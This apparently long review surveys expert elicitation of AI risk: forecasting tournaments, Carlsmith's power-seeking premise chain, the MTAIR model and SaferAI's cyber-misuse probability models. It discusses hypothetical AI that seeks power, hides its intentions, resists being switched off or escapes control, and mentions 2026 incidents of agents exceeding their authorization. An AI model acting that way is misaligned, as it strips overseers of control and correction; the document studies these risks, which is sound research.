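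Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have known answers, on subjects that include AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. The two groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had differed by a factor of eight, and their record on near-term questions gives no reason to prefer either figure. Weighting the forecasts by test scores, as in the carbon storage study, would therefore not have settled the disagreement.

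Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had expected an AI to win gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The experts were therefore closer on the speed of progress. The result has less bearing on the risk, because the skeptics already gave a 90% chance to very capable AI this century and based their low risk estimates on what would happen afterwards.

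The participants most worried about AI also made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. The organizers suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. That is possible, but the worried participants expected the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of 2022, so ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones also fit their own theory.

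Waiting for the outcome will not clearly show who was right. The skeptics' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%, so the probability of no catastrophe was 99.88% under the first and 80% under the second. If none occurs, someone who began by finding the two groups equally credible should then put 56% on the skeptics. The METR question could provide stronger evidence, but only if the answer is yes. A "yes" is 25 times as likely under the concerned group's median as under the skeptics', while a "no" is only 1.3 times as likely under the skeptics' median as under the concerned group's. The Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecast for 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

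*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown's CSET, argues that a single probability is often the wrong thing to ask for, because most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. The paper calls these bounds belief and plausibility. Similarly, an AI expert might say that the evidence supports a 1% risk but can't rule out 40%.

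If experts give ranges instead of single figures, two who seemed to disagree may turn out to agree, because one had reported a figure near the bottom of a shared range and the other a figure near the top. The drawback is that nearly everyone could honestly give a very wide range, and the answers would show less about where the experts differ.

### Who the experts are, and how long their answers last

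Researchers who build AI systems are not necessarily experts on the danger. Field quotes Yampolskiy, who argues that most of them specialize in a branch such as computer vision, and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on computer security. Conversely, Field's safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about technical machine learning, and some of the Institute's skeptics said they lacked the expertise for questions about computer hardware.

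If Morgan is right that human behavior is the difficulty, the panel should also include people who study governments, companies and wars, and these surveys contain few of them. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of how people responsible for national security weigh AI's risks, including the loss of control over advanced systems, against the pressure to deploy it.

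Interests complicate the choice further. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 study and helped choose the concerned group. Industry researchers earn their living from the technology they are asked to judge. A commenter on the Institute's summary argued that the two sides have unequal incentives, because the worried researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters may have a reputation for caution to protect. None of the studies measured such effects, but researchers could at least record who paid each expert and who nominated them.

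The answers also go out of date quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. The date by which they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated moved from 2164 to 2116. Climate scientists' estimates of climate sensitivity also rose between elicitations, but those were 15 years apart.

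## Causal diagrams and probability chains for AI risk

An expert's probability of catastrophe does not show how they think it would happen. Several groups have written down the steps that could lead to one, either as a diagram of boxes and arrows or as a chain of probabilities to multiply. They did this to clarify arguments among specialists or to estimate a risk, not to build an expert reference model, but a researcher building one for AI would still begin with their work.

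### A diagram of what specialists dispute

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main disputes about AI alignment, with notes in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Most of the boxes they explain are questions. An arrow means that an answer favors or disfavors another hypothesis, a danger or a kind of research. Some arrows are labeled "yes", "no" or "defer". People can defer if they think a question is still too vague to answer.

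| Hypothesis | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| An AI that acts as a single agent has a worthwhile advantage over a collection of separate systems | Whether developers will build an agent on purpose |
| Training can produce a system that pursues an aim of its own | Whether an agent could appear by accident |
| The first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be a goal-directed agent | How hard it will be to notice a failure in advance |
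| AI will improve its own design | Whether abilities will grow explosively after AGI |
| Abilities will jump suddenly | How many chances people will have to correct course |
| An AI that mostly accepts correction will tend to fix its remaining errors | Whether trial and error is a safe way to proceed |
| Today's machine learning can reach AGI | Whether safety research on current systems will stay relevant |
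| Small problems can pile up as people come to rely on AI | Whether a catastrophe could happen gradually |

The second hypothesis has a natural precedent. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people also pursue pleasure when it does nothing for reproduction.

Much of the diagram depends on whether AGI will be an agent or a large set of specialized AI services, none of which pursues long-term goals of its own. Someone who expects an agent may also expect it to hide its intentions, and so may want something close to a proof of safety before anyone uses it. Someone who expects services can accept more trial and error. The diagram shows the structural disagreement behind these different views on safety.

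An arrow in a causal diagram is only useful if the reason for it is recorded. A reader asked why one arrow led from agent-like AI to people being "economically outcompeted". One of the two authors replied that after a few months he could not be certain of the original reason. He then reconstructed a reason, which was that such AI competes with people and having goals makes the competition worse. The reader suggested a different arrow, but the author thought that connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

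Cottier and Shah also left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Leaving these out makes sense in a map of disputes, but an expert reference model needs the points of agreement most, because lay people may never have heard them. The choice of what to omit also depended on who counted as an expert. Cottier and Shah omitted the premise that human values are complex, but skeptics who expect training on human data to give an AI something like human values would dispute how much that complexity matters.

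A commenter noted that the diagram covers accidents but leaves out misuse of AI and the possibility that AI could make nuclear war more likely. The diagram also has no box for whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure. Several forecasters in the 2023 study lowered their estimates because governments had begun to pay attention, a reason they could not have shown on the diagram.

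### The MTAIR model and its missing numbers

Cottier later joined a larger team that tried to turn the diagram into a model that calculates probabilities. Its report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a model based on a literature review and discussions with experts. The inputs include progress in hardware and neuroscience, competition to build advanced AI, and analogies such as human evolution. The model uses these to estimate how and when machines will match people at most mental work, and how suddenly their abilities will grow after that.

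The model includes two main ways to prevent an AI from pursuing the wrong goals. Developers can get the goals right before they build the system, or correct it as they go. If both fail, the model includes two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single system, or a group working together, gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, people gradually lose control without any one actor taking over.

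An arrow in MTAIR shows that one thing is evidence for another, not necessarily that it causes the other. For example, the evolution of human intelligence may be evidence about how quickly AI will improve, but it does not cause AI to improve. In a diagram of radon in a house, nearly every arrow stands for a physical effect, so a researcher can compare the diagram with a resident's account of how the gas gets in. To make a similar comparison with MTAIR, the researcher would first have to remove the arrows that show only evidence.

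The model also cannot contain loops. For example, an accident might lead to regulation, which slows development and makes the next accident less likely. A modeler could represent this loop only by making separate boxes for earlier and later periods. The fuzzy cognitive maps of solar geoengineering allow loops, although their totals have no units.

The team planned to let users enter their own probabilities, use those of experts they selected, or use a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The software would then draw values at random many times to produce a distribution for each outcome. The team also wanted to include doubts about the exercise, such as the poor record of long-range forecasts and the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

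Before asking for numbers, the MTAIR researchers wanted to know whether experts meant the same things by the same words. They designed a card-sorting exercise in which experts group AI safety terms, add missing ones and explain their choices. The exercise is meant to show how experts divide up the subject, whereas experts in Granger Morgan's climate interviews sort cards by how strongly each factor influences a quantity. When the team described the method, it had tested the exercise only on its own members and had not found a clear way to summarize the results.

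Choosing the experts was harder. Only people who already work on AI safety are likely to understand a question such as whether training will produce systems with aims of their own. But most of them worry about the risk, so a panel that can answer the question will tend to lean toward concern.

The project produced few numbers. Englander, one of its leaders, wrote in an online comment that the team had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation. The 2022 report presents software that can take in probabilities, and the team demonstrated it with a model that already had them, Joe Carlsmith's chain of premises. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis, the demonstration used his chain as the "inside view", an estimate from the details of the case, and weighed it against an outside view, an estimate from more general considerations.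 With equal weights, an inside view of 5% and an outside view of 1% would give 3%.

### Carlsmith's chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith wrote in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, examines whether AI systems of a certain kind would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise in the argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

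| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
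| This grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith estimated the total risk at about 5%. He presented this as a first attempt to quantify the risk and called his views "rough, unstable". A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report by other writers.

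Small changes are enough to double the result. If each of the first five probabilities rises by about 14%, to 0.74, 0.91, 0.46, 0.74 and 0.46, the product is 10%. Someone comparing the two sets premise by premise would call this a mild parameter disagreement, even though the total doubles.

The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Even if the third premise is false, and safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones, a careless company could still release a dangerous one. People could also use an obedient AI to cause a disaster. The product is therefore an estimate of the risk by one route, and quoting it as p(doom) leaves out the others.

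*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives a shorter version of the argument. Some AI systems will be capable enough to be dangerous, some of these will develop goals that conflict with ours, some of those will seek power to achieve them, and people will lose control as a result. The second step requires only that some systems have bad goals, whereas Carlsmith's third premise compares how hard it is to build safe and dangerous systems. An expert could easily accept the first claim and reject the second, and so get different probabilities from the two chains.

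### Does a chain give too low an answer?

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report and published twelve of them. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist, and their estimates of the overall risk ranged from far below 0.1% to more than 50%. Later, 21 superforecasters answered a similar set of questions.

Some reviewers thought the form of the argument pushed the final probability down. People hesitate to give probabilities close to 1, and this caution compounds over a long chain. If the true probability of each of six steps is 0.9, the answer should be 53%. An expert who says 0.8 for each step gets 26%, and one who says 0.7 gets 12%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. They add that someone who really imagines the first four steps having happened may find the fifth almost certain.

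One reviewer objected that the chain lists what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, when it could list what must go right for humanity to reach safety. The concerned group in the 2023 study raised a similar objection.

A defender of the chain can answer that the multiplication is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Splitting a claim into parts can also reveal overconfidence, because people often overrate a story with many conditions when they judge it as a whole. For example, the fifth premise requires that AI systems overcome every attempt to stop them and that people never regain control. An expert who gives it 0.40 without considering these conditions separately may be overestimating it.

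Experts can test themselves for either bias. Carlsmith gives his third and fourth premises a joint probability of 0.26. An expert could estimate the two as a single event before seeing that figure. If the direct estimate is 0.5, at least one of the estimates needs another look. The expert can also state an overall probability before working through the chain. Neither test shows which answer is right, but a large gap shows that the estimate depends on how the question is asked.

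### Averaging the premises or the conclusions

Averaging a panel's answers at each step can give a different final figure from averaging the experts' conclusions, as the two-step climate example showed. The gap can be much larger over Carlsmith's six steps.

The average of the reviewers' totals is probably larger than the product of their average probabilities for each premise, because reviewers with high totals tend to give higher probabilities to several premises at once. A reviewer whose total is above 50% must have given every premise more than 0.5, and about 0.9 or more on average. A reviewer whose total is below 0.1% must have given at least one premise less than 0.32.

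The table combines Carlsmith's numbers with those of two invented reviewers, one much more worried than he is and one much less.

| Premise | Worried reviewer | Carlsmith | Skeptical reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems become possible | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Strong incentives | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Harmful power-seeking | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
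| Permanent loss of power | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Product | 58% | 5.1% | 0.04% | 6.3% |

Averaging the three conclusions gives 21%, more than three times the 6.3% from averaging the premises. The median conclusion is 5.1%. Pooling the panel premise by premise would give a figure close to Carlsmith's that barely reflects the worried reviewer's estimate.

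But the larger figure is not necessarily better, because one reviewer supplies more than 90% of it, as one expert did in the Livermore earthquake study. Even in a panel of twelve, a single reviewer at 50% would bring the average to at least 4%, whatever the other eleven said. A reader who sees only "21%" or "6.3%" cannot tell that nobody on this panel gave an estimate close to the first, or that only Carlsmith's is near the second.

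### Probability models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed numerical models of AI risk so far concern crime and espionage by people who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of them, covering scenarios that range from an amateur who alters invoices to a government that steals secrets. The nonprofit SaferAI led the project, with co-authors at organizations including RAND, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute.

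Each model estimates annual damage in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. The researchers first estimated these quantities for a world without useful AI, then asked how AI would change them. The invented figures below show how the factors combine. The last column gives each factor's share of the total increase, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

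| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 26% |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 47% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Damage per year | $10 million | $20.3 million | 2.03 | |

No factor grows by more than 40%, but the damage doubles. In the actual models, no single factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

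The probability of success is itself calculated from a chain of steps. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of what attackers do, grouped into 14 tactics such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. They kept only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. An expert estimates the probability of each step given success at the previous one, as Carlsmith did with his premises, and the model multiplies the estimates.

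The models are Bayesian networks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, explains why such networks suit cybersecurity. Data on attacks are scarce and soon out of date, and a network can combine them with expert judgment about what attackers want and can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using the same kind of network to set limits on risk, with evidence from benchmarks and from experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

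### How the experts supplied the numbers

To connect the models to particular AI systems, the researchers used two tests of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve every task up to a given difficulty.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on one scenario, in which criminals attack a small company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, which required 50 estimates per round, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range. They discussed their answers online, then each answered again alone. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*,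 SaferAI's account of the project, puts the cost of estimating one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

The researchers kept each expert's answers together, as the pooling example from the climate discussion suggests. In each run, the program picked one expert at random, with equal weights, and drew the values for all the factors from that expert's answers.

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the human experts, answering the same kinds of questions from the perspective of five invented professional backgrounds. The ransomware scenario was the only one where simulated and human answers could be compared. There, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the risk model combined these inputs, the calculated increase in risk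 from AI was sometimes more than ten times as high with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated ones. One human specialist checked the simulated answers for implausible values, but eight of the nine risk models still rest on simulated judgments.

Two of the human answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value for a factor with AI that was a third of the value without it, and the researchers suggest that this expert may have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. That could be a mistake, or the expert might have thought that the benchmark had no bearing on that factor, which would be a structural disagreement. The experts' written reasons for their estimates could show which it was.

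### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, because AI can write convincing personal emails and collect information about victims. For AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the models predicted much more damage. The experts were also less certain about this case, which nobody had yet observed.

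In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the damage. This is strange because attackers could choose not to use it. The researchers attribute the result partly to the simulated experts, who thought that AI tools would hinder attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

The second cause can lower the average even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline values are 10, 20 and 200, which average 48. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps slightly gives 15, 22 and 40, which average 24. The average falls by half even though the most likely value rises by 10%, so the final chart would show a drop in risk that nobody had predicted.

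The models can also show where attacks are most likely to fail. Researchers take the logarithm of each step's probability and calculate its share of the total. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines, but the order reversed with the AI of late 2025. So advice to a small company about which step to guard could go out of date within a few years.

The same calculation works for Carlsmith's chain. The two premises at 0.40, that safe systems are difficult to build and that power-seeking grows into permanent loss of control, each account for about 31% of the total. Raising either to 0.80 would double the chain's final probability. The last premise accounts for less than 2% of the total, so a panel with little time could skip it.

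A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that the chain improves the estimate. He thought that experts with a full description of an AI system would do better if asked directly for the likely damage. He wanted them to explain their answers so that others could check them, but saw little gain in multiplying many uncertain factors. He added that if attacks become profitable, their number may increase sharply. The model would then need an arrow from the probability of success to the number of attackers. Leaving out this arrow makes the estimated risk too low, as did leaving out the arrow from fog to ship collisions in the gas terminal studies. SaferAI lists the assumption that factors are independent among its open problems.

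Nobody has yet checked the models against records of real attacks, and the models assume that defenders do not respond to AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But publishing every factor lets a critic say which one is wrong, as Mandl and Lathrop could with the gas terminal reports.

The method would be hard to extend to an AI that escapes human control, although SaferAI plans to try. The method estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk, and if the baseline number of such escapes is zero, so is any multiple of it. An analyst would have to estimate the frequency directly, without past cases.

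### Where the models overlap

Burgman and colleagues describe a simple way to compare rival diagrams in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis*. In the Australian wildfire study, they shaded the factors that two groups' diagrams shared in one color and the unique factors in another, and drew the shared arrows more heavily. The workshop's organizers thought that comparing the diagrams was more useful than forcing an agreement. A similar comparison of the AI models gives this:

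| | Cottier and Shah | MTAIR | Carlsmith | Cyber-misuse models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | AI with its own goals, or gradual dependence on AI | AI with the wrong goals, or gradual loss of control | AI that seeks power | People who attack others |
| Meaning of a link | Evidence or a loose connection | Evidence | One premise, given the earlier ones | One step of an attack, given the previous one |
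| Human response | Correcting AI through trial and error | Correcting AI, and safety research | Inside the probability of losing control | Left out |
| Final harm | Several kinds of failure | Two kinds of catastrophe | Permanent loss of power | Dollars per year |
| Source of the numbers | None | Users or experts, mostly unfinished | Carlsmith, then reviewers | Nine experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the rest |

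In all four models, more capable AI can lead to more harm, and the harm depends on whether somebody stops it, although the cyber models hold the defenders' efforts fixed. The models differ most in where the harmful intention comes from. In the cyber models it comes from a person, whom the AI makes more effective, while in Carlsmith's chain it comes from the AI's own objectives. An expert who thinks AI will always be a tool could accept the whole cyber model and reject Carlsmith's third and fourth premises.

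Murray and colleagues and Carlsmith both describe harm in dollars. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. The amounts could end up close, but a combined diagram would need separate boxes for their causes, because people would cause the cybercrime losses and AI systems would cause the damage in Carlsmith's premise.

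The AI incidents of 2026, in which agents exceeded their operators' authorization, are evidence about the links from capability to unintended action and from human oversight to containment. They are much weaker evidence about the later link from a containable incident to a permanent loss of control.

None of these four models comes from skeptics, or from people who think the present harms of AI matter most. Judging by the skeptics' arguments in the 2023 study, their diagram would put slow adoption by companies, the need for physical machines and government restrictions between capable AI and power over people. It would probably also have an arrow from early accidents to stronger controls. Carlsmith's chain reduces all of this to a few low probabilities, so it can show that a skeptic disagrees but not why.

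A diagram of present harms might not include AGI. It could start with companies' decisions about what to build and sell, and lead to disinformation, inequality and autonomous weapons, the harms that one of Field's respondents named. The cyber models come closest to such a diagram because they start from crimes that already happen. But for simplicity they count only financial losses, and leave out the physical and psychological harm that Murray and colleagues acknowledge cyberattacks can cause.

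Software might help draw the missing diagrams. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that uses AI to turn written arguments into probability models. Meyer notes that Carlsmith spent months building his model by hand. A researcher could apply the system to essays by skeptics, but people seldom write down assumptions they think everybody shares, so each skeptic would still have to check the result.

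Interviews can produce models whose steps people can check sooner. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used structured interviews with experts to build "conditional trees" about AI risk, in which each branch is an event that will either happen or not by a given date. On average, the trees' questions about 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Experts may never agree on questions such as whether AGI will be a goal-directed agent, but they might agree on an event in the next few years that would change one of their minds.

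## Assessing lay understanding against a divided expert model

Researchers use an expert reference model to assess what lay people say about a risk. This works well when every expert would draw the same diagram. Experts' diagrams of AI risk differ even on where the danger comes from, so a lay remark can be correct on one diagram and a misconception on another.

### Coding an interview

To code an interview, researchers split the transcript into statements and try to place each one on the diagram. *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems* (Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues, 1999) lists the labels that the radon researchers used for statements that did not simply match the diagram. A misconception is false. A peripheral belief is correct but not very relevant, an indiscriminate belief is correct but imprecise, and a background belief is general knowledge. A valuation expresses what someone thinks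 is good or bad.

The table codes an invented interview against the radon diagram with ten arrows from the first section.

| Statement | Code |
|---|---|
| "It comes up out of the ground." | Matches the arrow from soil to indoor level |
| "It gets in through cracks in the basement." | Matches the arrow from floor to indoor level |
| "I open the windows, and that helps." | Matches the arrow from ventilation to indoor level |
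| "It can make you ill." | Indiscriminate: vaguely matches the arrow from dose to lung cancer |
| "Uranium miners breathed it in too." | Peripheral |
| "Radioactive things give off radiation." | Background |
| "Once it's in the walls, you never get rid of it." | Misconception |
| "The government should pay for the tests." | Valuation |

Completeness is the share of the expert diagram that the person mentioned. Here it is 3 out of 10 arrows, or 4 out of 10 if the vague one counts. Accuracy is the share of the person's factual statements that are correct, here 6 out of 7, or 86%. Researchers need both measures, because someone who says only that radon comes out of the ground would have 100% accuracy and 10% completeness.

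Someone who thinks the walls stay contaminated has no reason to pay for a fan, but neither figure shows that this misconception is the most important thing in the interview. Researchers therefore also have to report which arrows people miss or get wrong. Completeness can also be low just because a subject didn't come up, so interviewers start with open questions and ask more directed ones later.

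With only 37 interviews, there is a 15% chance of missing a belief that 5% of the population holds. If half the interviewees mention something, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, compared with about 3 points in a random sample of 1,000. This is why a questionnaire follows the interviews.

A questionnaire can suggest ideas that respondents didn't already have, which open interviews are meant to avoid. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* describes one solution. The researchers built an influence diagram of antibiotic resistance and chose causes, consequences and actions as their topics. They asked respondents to list everything they could think of under each topic, then showed them their own answers and asked follow-up questions.

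Another problem with true-or-false items is that a lucky guess looks like knowledge. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared three brochures about radon using a true-false test that let people say they were unsure. That option matters more when experts disagree, because "unsure" may then be the best answer.

### What counted as an error about climate change

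In *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) used interviews to study lay beliefs about a subject whose core science is settled. Respondents regarded global warming as bad and highly likely, and many thought it had already begun. They tended to confuse the thinning of the ozone layer with the greenhouse effect, and weather with climate. Many also named aerosol spray cans or pollution in general as a main cause of global warming.

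The researchers could treat these as errors because scientists agreed on the physics. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, while greenhouse gases trap heat. The spray-can belief is partly true, since the gases that damaged the ozone layer also trap heat, but they were never the main cause of warming. The belief could also lead people to avoid spray cans, feel they have done their part, and keep burning as much fuel as before.

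In the second part of the same study, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the interview results to write a questionnaire, which they gave to two well-educated groups. These were opportunity samples, made up of people who were easy to reach, so the results may not hold for the general public. The respondents had a poor grasp of two facts: that significant warming, if it occurs, will come mainly from carbon dioxide, and that most of the added carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels.

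In the early 1990s, climate scientists disagreed about how much the planet would warm, and the "if" in the first fact let the researchers mark an answer without taking a side. A scientist who expected 1 °C of warming and one who expected 5 °C could both accept the statement.

The belief that warming had already begun would have been harder to mark. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin note in *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (2017) that the IPCC's reports became steadily more certain between 1990 and 2014 that climate change is real and largely caused by people. An answer key might have listed the same belief as unproven in 1992 but would have listed it as correct in 2014.

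The two facts about carbon dioxide still held 17 years later, although experts' estimates of climate sensitivity had changed, so Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) could compare the 1992 survey with one from 2009 in *Now what do people know about global climate change?*. They report that by 2009 respondents had begun to distinguish between actions that address climate change and good environmental practice in general, but many still did not fully appreciate the role of carbon dioxide and fossil fuels.

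Even a settled key leaves some statements hard to code. *Got gas?*, a comparison of several rounds of interviews, reports that 85% of respondents in Pittsburgh in 1992 and 60% in Seattle in 2008 volunteered air pollution as a cause of climate change. A coder could call this belief indiscriminate, since the same chimneys emit smog and carbon dioxide. But many fine particles cool the planet, so for them the belief gets the direction of the effect wrong. The choice of label will affect the accuracy scores of most people in the sample.

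### One statement and three scoring rules

Suppose an interviewee says about AI that "the danger is people misusing it, not the machine itself." The statement contains two claims, that misuse can do serious harm and that the machine itself is not a danger.

The "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views that Field found among AI experts can each be drawn as a simplified diagram. Both diagrams have an arrow from misuse to harm. Only the agent diagram has a path in which a capable system develops its own aims, resists control and does harm.

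| Scoring rule | "Misuse can do serious harm" | "The machine itself is not a danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Only links that all experts share | Correct | Not scored |
| Each diagram separately: tool | Correct | Correct |
| Each diagram separately: agent | Correct | Misconception |
| Any link that some expert holds | Correct | Misconception |
| The same, but also accepting experts' denials | Correct | Correct |

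If 60% of the public agreed with the statement, a researcher using the agent diagram would report that most people have a misconception about AI, while one using the tool diagram would report that most people understand the danger, without either making a coding mistake.

Scoring only the links that all the experts share avoids this, but there may be few of them. If each expert independently accepts a given link with a probability of 95%, a panel of eight will accept it unanimously 66% of the time, and a panel of twenty 36% of the time. Adding experts therefore shrinks the set of scored links, and one eccentric panelist can remove a link that everybody else considers obvious. Researchers can require only 90% agreement, say, but then they have to justify that threshold.

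Lazo and colleagues used a much lower threshold for agreement on ecosystems, because ecologists disagreed about how to describe the basic concept. Six ecologists separately arranged cards into diagrams, and the researchers kept every concept that appeared in at least half of them. They found no recommended cut-off in the literature, but most concepts fell well above or well below 50%, so the exact number made little difference. The radon researchers had not needed a cut-off, because a single physicist drew their diagram and several other experts agreed with it.

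A cut-off of one half works badly for a polarized subject. If three of six experts think that research on a technology raises a risk and three think it lowers it, both views qualify and the diagram includes two contradictory arrows. A few people can also reverse a bare majority. In Field's survey, 51% expected drives for self-preservation. If all the respondents answered that question, two changes of mind would have turned that majority into a minority.

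Scoring against each diagram separately keeps the disagreement visible and shows whether it matters. If average accuracy is 80% on one diagram and 78% on the other, the dispute hardly affects the assessment of the public. If it is 80% and 45%, the researchers have to give both figures. With ten experts, each person would have ten scores, and a summary such as "correct on six diagrams out of ten" would depend on how many experts the researchers recruited from each camp.

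Accepting any link that some expert holds favors the experts who draw more arrows. In the table, a diagram that combines everyone's arrows includes the path to an AI with its own aims, because one camp drew it. The interviewee who denies that path is then counted as wrong, although the other camp denies it too.

A researcher can count any claim or denial as correct if some expert would make it. But then "the machine will turn on us" and "the machine will never turn on us" both count as correct, and a person who says both in the same interview gets a perfect accuracy score. The rule still excludes beliefs that no expert holds, such as the belief that AI is safe because it cannot affect anything outside a computer.

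Letting people express uncertainty does not remove the problem. Suppose respondents give a probability that AI will develop harmful aims of its own, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the correct answer, which is 1 on the agent diagram and 0 on the tool diagram. Someone who says 0% or 100% gets a penalty of 0 on one diagram and 1 on the other, averaging 0.5. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 on both, so a person with no idea does better on average than a committed expert from either camp.

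### What "the machine itself" might mean

The interviewer should ask what the interviewee means before anyone scores the statement. "The machine itself" could mean an AI with its own aims, which experts dispute, or a machine that makes mistakes. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes. The chatbot suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts and gives no warning. Nobody misused the chatbot and it had no hostile aim, but the friend could end up in the hospital. Few experts in either camp would agree with an interviewee who thinks AI is harmless unless somebody misuses it.

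The statement could also mean that misuse is a bigger danger than the machine itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group's extinction forecasts clearly contradict that ranking, while the skeptics' forecasts narrowly support it. People who worry about fraud or fake images would have a different ranking in mind.

Conditional wording, which worked for climate change, can let a questionnaire cover some of the disputed claims. An item could ask whether an AI with a harmless goal might still resist being switched off if that would keep it from reaching the goal. Some experts who doubt that anyone will build such a system could accept the reasoning. But experts who think people can always switch off an AI might reject even the conditional statement, so the researcher would have to test each item on both camps first.

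### Studies of how people see AI risk

No published study appears to have drawn an expert influence diagram of AI risk in general and coded lay interviews against it. The closest is a study by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, where the mental-models approach began. They started with a list of failure modes, which are recurring ways that generative AI and the people who build or use it cause harm. They then wrote 24 short scenarios, many based on reported incidents, in which a fictional chatbot called Waso illustrates 12 of these failure modes. Eight specialists in responsible AI judged which failure mode each scenario illustrated, and 960 people in the United States took a survey that used the scenarios.

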